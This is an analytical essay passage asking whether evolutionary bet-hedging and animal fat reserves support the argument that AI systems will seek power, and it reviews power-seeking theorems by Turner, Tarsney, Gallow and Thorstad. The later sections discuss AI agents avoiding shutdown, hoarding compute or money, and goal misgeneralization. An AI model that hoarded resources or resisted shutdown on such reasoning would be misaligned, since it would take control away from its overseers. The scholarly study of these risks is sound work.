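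Grafen explains why organisms so often look as if they are hedging. If the population leaves very few offspring in one kind of year, a mutant that does well in that kind of year can spread. A strategy that resists every such mutant must therefore produce enough offspring in each kind of year, or, in his phrase, "cover all bases". This also tends to limit how much its yields vary.

An agent that cared about its share of the population would do well to go against the majority. When four-fifths of the seeds germinate, staying dormant scores 2.55, so the agent should hold something in reserve for a year that ruins the others. This is the closest the reply comes to supporting an inference from bet-hedging to a desire for reserves. But when only a fifth of the seeds germinate, germinating scores 1.89, and the same agent would do better to give up its reserve and gamble. Whether it wants reserves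 therefore depends on what the others are doing, not just on the weather being unpredictable.

### A gamble that looks worse to the individual

Economists have studied the same problem by asking what attitudes to risk natural selection would give people. The standard theory of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection produces such agents when the environment is fixed. When the environment varies at random, he found that selection favours a type that is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to risk that affects everyone at once, and whose choices no longer fit the theory.

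Okasha retells an example of Robson's in which selection favours a choice that looks plainly worse to the person making it. In the first gamble, a single coin toss decides whether everyone who takes it leaves 9 offspring or 1. In the second, each individual tosses a separate coin and leaves 8.5 offspring or 1. Anyone thinking only of their own offspring should take the first gamble, which has the same odds and a higher best outcome. But a type that always takes the first gamble grows only 3-fold a year in the long run, while a type that always takes the second grows 4.75-fold. No utility function that rises with one's own number of offspring can rank the second gamble above the first.

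Curry (2001) replies in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* that if people care about how many offspring they have relative to the population average, the choice becomes a game, because the value of each gamble depends on what others choose. Curry proves that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a distribution of choices at which nobody would gain by switching, and that selection favours this distribution.

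The repair works for Robson's gambles. Suppose nearly everyone takes the gamble with the shared coin, making the population average either 9 or 1. Someone who defects to the separate coins leaves 4.75 offspring on average in both kinds of year. That is about half the population average in a good year and 4.75 times the average in a bad one, for a score of 2.64, so defecting is the sensible choice. The advantage shrinks as more people defect, and once everyone has switched, the shared coin scores slightly better, at 1.05. The two choices score equally when about 7 per cent of people take the shared coin.

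That last detail shows that McNamara's theorem assumes that, for any two possible behaviours, some mutation exists for every random mixture of them. Grafen admits that this is untrue but thinks it is often reasonable to assume it. If there were only two types, one for each gamble, the type with separate coins would take over completely. A rare individual that took the shared coin would still have an expected relative fitness of 1.05, higher than that of everyone around it, but its line would almost certainly die out. Individuals in that population would therefore not be maximizing expected relative fitness.

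Okasha sees no contradiction between Robson and Curry, because they describe the outcomes differently. Robson counts offspring, while Curry counts offspring as a multiple of the average. Apparent irrationality often disappears when one describes the outcomes in more detail. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but it also shows how easy it is to make an agent look rational on paper. It is harder to say whether any organism could have the preferences that Curry describes.

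### Could an organism keep track?

Okasha doubts that individuals maximize relative fitness, because to act on it they would need to know how many offspring everyone else was having, which is "probably outright impossible for most organisms". Something similar did evolve with kin. Cooperating with a relative can be genetically advantageous even when defecting would be better for oneself, and people do care about their relatives. But recognizing a sister is much easier than estimating the average fertility of a population. Evolution may only be able to produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, even though these motives will sometimes lead them to take the wrong gamble. Heller and Nehama also think it implausible that individuals knew what the whole population was doing during most of human evolution.

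Even one's own offspring are hard to learn from, because there are so few of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options, one that yields two offspring with probability two-thirds and otherwise one, and another with these odds reversed. An individual who tries each option once, keeps the one that did better and guesses when they tie will settle on the worse option a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better option avoids this mistake because it draws on the experience of many ancestors. If organisms can't reliably maximize their number of offspring by counting them, it is hard to believe that they maximize relative fitness by dividing that count by a population average.

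They might have a cruder attitude that serves the same purpose, such as a dislike of taking the same risk as everyone else. Ryan Oprea and Robalino looked for such an attitude in experiments they reported in 2024, which Robson and Robalino describe. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. People playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

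The experimenters then linked participants' outcomes to other people's without changing anyone's own odds. In one version, a participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 others, who all faced the same laser. People took slightly less risk, but they may have been uneasy about gambling for others. So in another version they chose only for themselves, while seeing the stacks of 30 people exposed to the same shot. They were again more cautious than when they played alone. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung the participant's stack from the ceiling, so that a shot that missed the others tended to hit the participant's.

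This is evidence that people have roughly the preference that Curry's theory requires. The effect is small, about the size of the difference in risk-taking between men and women. The theory also concerns whole populations, so applying it to 31 people in a laboratory assumes that people carry a rule of thumb over from large groups to small ones. Robson and Orr (2021) see the same aversion in the stock market, where people invest far less than their attitudes to other risks would predict. In both cases, people prefer not to share a common fate. Someone could satisfy that preference by taking a different gamble from their neighbours, without keeping anything in reserve.

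Theorists also disagree about whether selection should have produced this aversion. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, model a population that reproduces continuously instead of once a year. In their model, selection favors the same attitude to aggregate and idiosyncratic risk when fluctuations only change birth and death rates. It favors less tolerance of aggregate risk only when disasters kill part of the population all at once. Robson and Robalino reply that the model gives individuals of every age the same fertility and mortality. When these depend on age, as they do in any species that matures before it breeds, the difference in attitudes generally returns.

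### Different attitudes from one genotype

Individuals don't need to track the population if selection has already produced the right mix of attitudes to risk. In Heller and Nehama's model, a single genotype produces all the different attitudes in the fastest-growing population. In one of their examples, individuals choose between having exactly one offspring and taking a gamble that gives everyone who takes it either 4 or 0.25, with equal chances. If everyone has the same attitude, they all make the same choice, and the population doesn't grow in the long run either way. If half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by 25 per cent a generation.

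A simple spread of attitudes to risk comes close to the best possible result. The range that Heller and Nehama found, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, runs from 0 to 2 on a standard scale of risk aversion, with the geometric mean at 1. They simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a risky one, with the terms changing every generation. The population's growth factor fell 7.7 per cent short of the best achievable when everyone was at 0, 2.1 per cent short when everyone was at 1, the best shared attitude, and only 0.14 per cent short when people were spread evenly between 0 and 2.

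The exact optimum would require attitudes so complicated that they violate expected utility theory, and Heller and Nehama conjecture that the burden of the extra brainpower would outweigh the last 0.14 per cent of benefit. They also cite a study of life insurance data in which about 80 per cent of people fell between 0 and 2. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the model is about gambles over offspring, the data are about money, and many other theories would also predict that people differ and mostly dislike risk.

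In this case the lineage's hedge does appear in the minds of individuals, but none of them prefers the hedge itself. In the example, the bolder half want the gamble and the more timid half want the sure thing, and the population is safe because they disagree. The gamblers leave 1.6 times the average number of offspring in good years and 0.4 times the average in bad ones. The others leave 0.4 times the average in good years and 1.6 times in bad ones, so both halves score 1 on the relative measure. The differences in temperament spread the population's risk, as the lottery among the seeds does. Someone who knew only that selection had hedged this population's risks could not predict which choice a given member would make.

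### Maximizers without motives

The reply shows that one can describe each member of a hedging lineage as doing the best it can by a well-defined measure. This description is useful, and Patsy Haccou and Yoh Iwasa showed in one of the 1995 papers that it also covers organisms with partial information. Selection leads these organisms to maximize their expected relative fitness given whatever cue they have received. The geometric mean principle ranks whole strategies over many years and gives no such guidance about a single decision. Grafen adds that biologists will always need words like "selfish" and "conflict", and that the best protection against anthropomorphism is to tie such words to an exact mathematical analogy.

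An analogy of this kind doesn't require a mind. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson gives the example of a cactus, which biologists can treat as an agent whose goal is survival and whose spines are a strategy for keeping herbivores away. According to Okasha, the biological facts that justify this way of speaking are typically not psychological. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to defend such descriptions on empirical grounds.

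Robson and Robalino draw on earlier work to distinguish three senses of utility. Representational utility is a device for describing what an agent chooses, substantive utility is brain activity that drives the choice, and hedonic utility is what the agent feels as pleasure. The theorem about relative fitness supplies utility only in the representational sense. It would hold for seeds, bacteria or any other entities that reproduced at the right rates, and it gives no reason to expect a felt or represented drive to keep options open.

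Robson and Robalino argue that people do have substantive utility, and their explanation of why it evolved has little to do with bet-hedging. They compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows things about day-to-day conditions that the owner can't, so the owner does better by leaving the decisions to the manager and supplying the right incentives. Similarly, an animal can see where food is this week. Selection can't have built in a response to something so recent, but it can give the animal a liking for certain foods and leave it to find them. On this account, real preferences evolve where individuals have local information to act on. A seed in Cohen's model has no such information, and a fixed probability of germinating works just as well for it.

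## How individual organisms come to keep reserves and avoid risk

Unlike a seed in Cohen's model, a small bird in winter gets new information about food and weather every day and acts on it many times before it breeds. It also keeps a literal reserve of body fat for its own use. Someone arguing from evolution to AI could therefore start from birds instead of desert annuals. Behavioural ecologists have studied such animals closely since the 1980s, and they mostly explain the animals' caution without bet-hedging.

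### The small bird in winter

A great tit benefits from being light during the day, because extra weight makes it slower to dodge a hawk. At night it burns fat to stay warm, and it dies if the fat runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that the bird burns 2.5 grams of fat every night, and that each gram it stores adds one percentage point to the chance that a predator catches it before nightfall. It should store 2.5 grams, which gives it a 97.5 per cent chance of surviving until morning. Now suppose that it burns 2 grams on half of all nights and 3 grams on the other half, and can't predict which kind of night is coming. The average is the same, but a bird that still stores 2.5 grams has an even chance of starving. It should store 3 grams and accept the slightly higher risk from predators.

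The extra half gram is insurance, because it raises the bird's own expected survival whether or not its neighbours face the same cold. It is worth carrying only if it prevents more deaths than it causes. If the cold nights came once in 200, the third gram would save the bird about once in 200 nights and get it killed once in 100, so the bird would do better without it. According to *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, birds keep smaller reserves where predators are abundant.

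Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, state that an animal's chance of survival drops steeply when its reserves fall below some threshold and declines only gently as they rise above it. Too little fat is therefore worse than too much, so uncertainty about food raises the best level of reserves. In the formal model they describe, the size of this increase depends on how harmful it is to carry fat. When the harm is great, the best level hardly changes as food becomes less predictable.

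Experiments on starlings are broadly consistent with this. In *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance* (2021), Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues gave 69 young starlings either constant access to food or food that disappeared unpredictably for five hours on five days of each week. By the nineteenth week, Bateson and Pepper report, the birds with the unreliable supply were about 2.7 per cent heavier, although they had eaten slightly less in total. Their plucked feathers grew back more slowly and their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster. They had apparently stored the fat by using less energy to repair their bodies. In another experiment, starlings had to peck a key that only sometimes produced food. They pecked more often and ate more when food was available, but still took in less food each day, and they too gained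 weight.

These birds built up fat mainly by using less energy, while their total food intake fell. The source of the fat matters when comparing it with power-seeking.

Food that disappears at irregular times is both scarcer and less predictable, and Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, separated the two. Sixteen starlings went without food for five hours on half the days of a 32-day experiment. For eight of them, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour beforehand. The other eight saw green equally often, but it did not predict when food would disappear. The birds without a useful warning were heavier overall, once the researchers adjusted for how recently each bird had gone without food. The researchers had also predicted that these birds would gain weight faster, but they did not. Unexpectedly,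 the birds that got the warning ate less during the hour before the food disappeared. They then lost less weight while it was gone, probably because they had already begun to save energy.

Some birds, such as zebra finches, don't put on weight when food is unpredictable, and even starlings lose weight if the interruptions are severe enough. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, reduced and interrupted the food of 56 captive great tits for about a week and found no change in their weight. The 42 birds whose metabolism they measured used about 7 per cent less energy at rest. Individual animals do keep extra reserves as insurance, but these amount to a few per cent of body weight, and an animal may respond to the same danger by lowering its energy needs.

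### Why a hungry animal gambles

An animal can also be cautious by preferring a steady source of food to a variable one. Suppose it can have two mealworms for certain or an even chance of none or four, so that the average is two either way. It should take the certain pair if the third and fourth worms would help its survival less than the first two, and gamble if they would help more. In the first case its returns are concave, meaning that each extra worm adds less than the one before, and in the second they are convex. The general rule is Jensen's inequality, by which variation around an average lowers the expected return when returns are concave and raises it when they are convex.

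Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* illustrates the convex case with a traveller who is stranded without money and needs $900 to get home. The traveller can take $800 for certain or toss a coin for $1,000. The toss pays only $500 on average, but the traveller should choose it because $800 won't buy the ticket.

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens applied this reasoning to a small bird that must reach a certain level of reserves by nightfall. If steady foraging will get it there, the bird should avoid variable food, which could leave it short. If steady foraging will leave it short, the bird should choose the variable food, because only a lucky run can save it. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. The bird wants the same thing in both cases, and its choice depends on how much it has already eaten.

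The rule grew out of experiments on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that well-supplied juncos preferred a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds, whereas juncos short of energy preferred one that varied around the same average. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) offered Indian rock lizards the choice of mealworms described above. Over 28 trials, well-fed lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable one 10 times. The reversal is clear but not dramatic, since each group still picked its less favoured dish in more than 40% of its choices.

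Even pea plants behave this way. Researchers split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, one constant and one variable. When the average was very low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one. Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers, stressed that they did not conclude that plants are intelligent in the human sense. Each plant adjusts its own exposure to risk, so the pattern can't be attributed to the lineage. But a pea plant has no nervous system, so if it can behave this way, the behavior is poor evidence of a motive.

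Evidence from animals in general fits the rule less well. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky patches when the journey between patches was short, as the rule predicts. When longer journeys made food scarcer, they became indifferent to risk but did not seek it. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* notes that animals usually dislike variation in the amount of food but almost universally prefer variation in the wait for it. A rule based only on energy reserves doesn't explain that difference. Threshold models show when gambling would benefit an animal, but they predict less reliably what a given animal will do.

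People show some of the same pattern. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) asked 472 adults in Britain and France to make hypothetical choices between a sure sum and an even chance of €800. The researchers assumed that people try above all to stay over a "desperation threshold", the level at which they can meet their basic needs. People just above it therefore have much more to lose by gambling than people below it. As predicted, willingness to gamble fell and then rose as people felt less secure about their homes, jobs and subsistence. This fall and rise did not appear when the researchers used household income relative to unavoidable bills. They point out that poor people in their model have the same preferences as everyone else and differ only in their circumstances.

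### How much of the caution is hedging?

Haaland and colleagues (2018) worked out how to separate the part of an animal's caution that is insurance from the part that is conservative bet-hedging. They considered a trait for which fitness falls abruptly on one side of the best value and gradually on the other. A bird's laying date is an example if chicks that hatch a little late do somewhat worse, while chicks that hatch too early all starve. The best date also shifts unpredictably from year to year.

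They first find the trait value with the highest arithmetic mean fitness. This value lies on the safe side of the peak, away from the cliff, and its distance from the peak is insurance. They then find the value with the highest geometric mean fitness, which lies slightly further from the peak, and count only the additional distance as conservative bet-hedging.

When Haaland and colleagues replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, the best value on the model's scale rose from 0.60 to 0.77 under mild fluctuations, a difference they give as 27 per cent. Under the strongest fluctuations it rose only from 0.771 to 0.783, or 1.6 per cent. They conclude that hedging adds little to insurance. But these percentages appear to be measured from a point about 0.37 below the peak, which makes the insurance look larger than it is. Measured from the peak, insurance shifts the best value by about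 0.23 under mild fluctuations, and hedging shifts it by another 0.17. Under the strongest fluctuations, the shifts are 0.40 and 0.01. So hedging may explain a good part of an animal's caution when conditions vary moderately, and almost none when they vary a great deal.

Hedging by caution matters least where the environment is most erratic, because strong fluctuations favour diversified hedging. A genotype whose members differ widely in the trait already has some that suit each year, so it gains little from moving them all further from the cliff.

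Insurance and hedging can also lead to the same behaviour. Haaland and colleagues cite a model of great tits in which the laying dates that maximized expected fitness were often close to those that minimized variation in fitness. Laying later than the apparent optimum would therefore not be enough on its own to show that the birds were hedging. The simpler explanation would be that late laying was best for each bird.

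### One decision or many

In 2019, Haaland and colleagues, the same research group, used simulations to show how the number of decisions in a lifetime affects the balance. They simulated populations of 5,000 individuals over 2,000 seasons and ran each combination of conditions 100 times. A gene set each individual's probability of gambling on a payoff of 0.2 or 3.8 instead of taking the sure 1.8. Individuals made one, two, five or ten decisions, then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff.

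Payoffs therefore add within a lifetime but multiply across generations. A bad result in one of ten decisions merely lowers the total, whereas a bad result in the only decision can ruin a lineage if all its members share it. When everyone who gambles has the same luck each time, the formula in the paper gives these long-run values:

| Decisions per lifetime | Risky option, long-run payoff per decision | Safe option |
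|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

The simulated populations accordingly evolved to play safe when individuals made one decision per lifetime and shared the same luck. When individuals made ten decisions, they gambled nearly all the time, however closely their luck was linked.

They also gambled when individuals' luck was mostly independent, even if each made only one decision. In one such setting, five-eighths of the gamblers get the high payoff in a good season and three-eighths in a bad one. A lineage of gamblers then multiplies by 2.45 in a good season and 1.55 in a bad one, for a long-run factor of about 1.95, which is above 1.8. When luck was entirely independent, the gene for gambling spread even though half the population left hardly any offspring each season.

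In a second version, Haaland and colleagues gave each individual an energy level and made its fitness returns convex when that level was low, as in the energy budget rule. Hungry individuals could then improve their expected fitness by gambling. Selection stopped them from gambling only if they made one or perhaps two decisions in a lifetime and both their energy levels and their luck were closely correlated with everyone else's.

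An animal makes a great many foraging decisions before it breeds, so Haaland and colleagues think bet-hedging is unlikely to have shaped its response to variable food. They think bet-hedging is more likely to matter for choices an animal makes once or a few times, such as whether to migrate or how many eggs to lay. Even with these choices, a long-lived animal that breeds in many seasons may do better to take the risk each time, provided one season's luck doesn't carry over to the next.

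### When every individual plays safe

Conservative bet-hedging is nonetheless an exception to the claim that only the genotype hedges. Joschinski and Bonte, in *Trans-generational plasticity and bet-hedging*, give an example based on aphids, which multiply all summer but survive the winter only as dormant eggs. Suppose early and late winters are equally likely. One genotype keeps reproducing until the average date of the first frost, and leaves 100 offspring if winter is late and 1 if it is early. A cautious genotype stops sooner and always leaves 11. The first genotype averages 50.5 offspring, but its geometric mean is only 10, so the cautious genotype does better in the long run.

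Every aphid of the cautious genotype avoids risk, even though this greatly reduces its own expected number of offspring. Unpredictability has therefore favoured caution in each individual through bet-hedging itself, as a defender of the inference needs to show. The objection applies to diversified hedging but not to this case.

The exception is probably narrow. Joschinski and Bonte add a genotype that gives half its offspring the early date and half the late one. It multiplies by 55.5 or 6 depending on the winter, a geometric mean of about 18. After two late winters and two early ones, a single founder would have 10,000 descendants if its genotype were risky, 14,641 if it were cautious and 110,889 if it were mixed. Haaland and colleagues note that in earlier models with two kinds of environment, a generalist that coped moderately well with both never outperformed a suitable mixture of specialists.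 If a genotype can diversify its offspring, selection will often favor that over making them all cautious.

Convincing field examples are also scarce. Many birds lay fewer eggs than would maximize their average output, perhaps because small broods survive much better in bad years. That could be conservative hedging if bad years affect the whole population. The large seeds of some desert plants could also be a hedge. They survive bad conditions better than small ones, but a plant can make fewer of them. If a plant's seeds all land in the same conditions, large seeds are a hedge. If they scatter widely enough to meet the full range of conditions every year, large seeds may simply give the highest average return, which would make them insurance. Biologists can't tell which by examining a seed, because it is equally robust in both cases.

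### Flexibility that an individual carries

Plasticity is another way an individual organism can prepare for change. Joschinski and Bonte compare it with diversified hedging by how the probability of an outcome, such as germination, changes with an environmental cue. In a perfectly plastic plant, no seeds germinate below some level of the cue and all germinate above it, while in a plant that only hedges, the probability of germination is the same whatever the cue. Real organisms can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how informative the cue is.

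A plastic individual can gain option value by waiting for information. For example, the starlings that learned the meaning of the green bowl changed their behaviour only when the warning came, and great tits adjust their laying date to the spring. If the inference to AI needs examples of living things that keep a choice open until they know more, plastic individuals provide them.

Plasticity depends on having something to learn, though, and responding to a useless cue only makes individuals vary at random. In one experiment that Joschinski and Bonte cite, engineered yeast evolved a response to estradiol, a hormone unrelated to the yeast's fitness, and the resulting variety helped the population in a fluctuating environment. The less predictable the world is, the less it favours individuals that keep their options open in order to learn.

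In the 1990s, the palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that repeated swings in climate and habitat favoured individual human ancestors who could cope with many kinds of surroundings over those suited to one. According to this idea, called variability selection, the process led to larger brains and toolmaking. The hypothesis is hard to test because it relies largely on matching the dates of fossils and stone tools to records of past climate.

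Even if Potts is right, versatility and reserves are different, and an animal with more of one may need less of the other. A forager that can switch to roots when fruit runs out has less reason to store fruit. The starlings that could foresee a shortage were lighter than those that couldn't.

### From animals to other agents

Insurance is the best biological evidence for the inference. It shows that blind optimization can build individuals that respond to uncertainty by enlarging their own reserves, and it avoids the shift from lineage to individual that undermines the argument from dormant seeds. But the same reasoning applies to any agent, evolved or not, for which running short is much worse than having too much and keeping reserves has little downside. Natural selection is one way to produce behaviour suited to those conditions. Whether training would do the same depends partly on whether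 shortages occur within the episodes on which a system is scored.

These reserves are also modest. A bird carries only as much extra fat as an uncertain winter requires, which falls short of power-seeking. It stops adding fat when the danger from predators outweighs the danger of starvation. A defender of the inference can reply that an AI might face no such limit. If holding extra computing power or money had almost no downside for the AI, its best reserve under the same model would be much larger, and the people around it might find a large reserve as troubling as a deliberate bid for power. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about the downsides of reserves for an AI, and the weight of starlings is not evidence for or against that assumption.

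The biology of risk is even less helpful, because it predicts gambling as readily as caution. A starved lizard may gamble where a satisfied one would not, because it is further from what it needs. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) describes a similar pattern in a model of a single mutant spreading through an established population. A mutant with a higher average payoff than the residents was usually more likely to spread if it gave up some of that average for steadier payoffs. A mutant with a lower average sometimes did better with more variable payoffs, especially if the environment changed slowly enough for it to exploit a long favourable spell. The model compares types rather than individuals, but in both cases risk is more likely to help those that are behind.

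An agent that gambles in this way gives up reserves. The stranded traveller turns down a guaranteed $800, which would have paid for food and a bed, for an even chance of getting home. Similarly, an AI system that was sure to fail at its task by ordinary means would have reason to risk everything it had on a long shot. This could be more dangerous than hoarding, but it is a different danger. Predicting whether an agent will hoard or gamble requires knowing how its success varies with its resources, how much it has now, and how many more chances it will get.

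## The case that AI power-seeking needs no support from biology

Many people who worry about power-seeking AI reason from facts about an agent's situation, such as how much it has, how much it needs and how many chances it has left. These are facts about its situation whatever process produced the agent. If the objection about bet-hedging is right, these people can no longer use bet-hedging as an illustration, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

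The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out that argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012 by combining two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system's intelligence is no guide to its goals. Bostrom inferred from the second thesis, instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same means, whatever their final goals. This reasoning requires only an agent with a goal, which might come from evolution, training or a programmer.

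Without biology, though, the argument loses evolution as a real example of optimization producing creatures that keep reserves. Its support then has to come from proofs about idealized agents and from the behaviour of AI systems.

### What an agent gains by waiting

Unpredictability matters to the argument because it can create option value, the benefit of being able to choose later. Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes. One contains 10 and the other nothing, and the agent has no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 5 on average. If the agent gives up 1 to wait until someone reveals which box holds the 10, it will open that box, so waiting is worth 9. If it gives up 1 to wait and learns nothing, the odds are unchanged, so waiting is worth only 4.

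Most real cues fall somewhere between perfect and useless. If the cue is right with probability *q*, waiting has an expected payoff of 10*q* − 1, which exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 0.6. A cue that was right 55 per cent of the time would improve the agent's chances, but not by enough to justify waiting. Option value therefore depends on at least some of the uncertainty resolving before the agent has to choose.

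Diversified bet-hedging is most useful in the opposite circumstances, when a lineage lacks information and an individual would gain nothing by waiting. If a hundred bearers of one genotype face the same pair of boxes without any cue and all open the left one, the lineage collects either 1,000 or nothing. If half of them open each box, it collects 500 for certain. The average is 5 per individual either way, but the divided lineage can't end up with nothing. If a reliable cue had arrived in time, they should all have followed it and collected 1,000.

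This disanalogy is separate from the one about levels of selection. It would remain even if a lineage were an agent with its own motives, because the lineage would be hedging against ignorance that lasts until it is too late to respond. An individual that keeps its options open expects to learn more while it can still choose between them. Holding reserves often depends on the same expectation. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, a traveller's taxi fare is valuable because, if the bus breaks down, the traveller will find out in time to call a taxi.

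### A theorem about options

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and later rewards count for less. The agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might have. The philosopher David Thorstad explains their result and then criticizes it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

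A small example shows how the proof works. An agent that cares only about where it ends up can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to settle. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If the room had nine places and every reward were different, shutdown would be best in one case in ten.

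Turner and colleagues generalized this counting. Suppose that the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and that the agent can reach each set only through its own action. Then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the action with more futures as favour its rival. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally and doesn't model training. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

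In the small example, the agent can predict the result of every move, but the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. An agent that wants one corner of the room enters to reach that corner, and the other places to settle are worth nothing to it. So the theorem, like Cohen's model of seeds, does not describe a drive to keep options open. But it does concern the choices of individual agents, and for most goals those choices would include staying switched on.

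### How general is the pull of power?

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops many of these assumptions. Tarsney's agent can face any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and it maximizes expected utility with goals drawn at random, without favoring any outcome. He defines its power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position is better in every direction, as extra money or computing power might make it, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

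An agent usually has more power in this sense if it survives, because by doing nothing it can get much the same result as if it were dead. Free information never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can ignore it. But an agent can lose power by giving something up to get a cue, as the boxes show.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and a coin toss decides between the other two. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes is certain to get one of them in A, but has only an 80 per cent chance in B.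 An agent that wants only one outcome has a 50 per cent chance of getting it in A and a 60 per cent chance in B. We therefore can't predict which position an agent would seek without knowing something about its goals.

The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power is attractive for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. One agent's power also need not come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by speaking up.

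In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes whether power is useful to have from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but becoming one isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

Gallow also assigns goals at random but lets the agent care about how a result comes about. For example, a machine that calculates π might prefer not to pause to seize more computers. On this assumption, an agent with random goals choosing once between two actions is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings resources.

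With three or more actions to choose from, an agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others each have two equally likely results. If the agent's liking for each result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the certain action is best about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. This has nothing to do with caution, because an average of two draws tends to lie nearer the middle than a single draw, so the certain action is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

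Gallow finds two more biases, towards preserving one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the first in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about means and ends. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what its improved self will choose.

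Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts mainly because they describe outcomes differently. If an agent cares only about where it ends up, more routes can only help, but if it also cares how it gets there, it may dislike the extra routes. Tarsney replies that a random agent is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so such preferences needn't remove the overall tendency. This is reasonable if the goals are random. The critics' most important objection starts from the fact that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

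### From many possible goals to the goals an AI will have

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still spare its rivals if it cares even modestly about the people who live in them.

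One of Thorstad's arguments replaces the theorem's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments of the rewards favour going there. If agents would go, power-seeking has an easy remedy. But a sensible agent might regard one bout of sheep-counting as much like another. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they would tend to avoid shutdown relied on that number.

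Even where the counting is sound, it concerns values that an agent might have had. The theorems assume almost nothing about what designers do, a feature that Thorstad (2024) calls "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values is mathematically simple, but Thorstad's upbringing could not easily have produced the swapped version. Likewise, the theorem does not show that a developer who trains an AI to accept shutdown came close to training one that resists it.

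Defenders can reply that training goes wrong in practice. Thorstad agrees, and describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. However, Thorstad doubts that such errors will be large enough to support their case in systems that understand human values. When asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer, the language model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a model may act differently when it has a real task and the means to carry it out.

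Tarsney's better reply is that the worry doesn't require proof. An even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to justify it. The critics have shown that the theorems don't establish such a probability, but to show that it is low, they would still need evidence about the goals and habits that training produces.

### What language models say they would do

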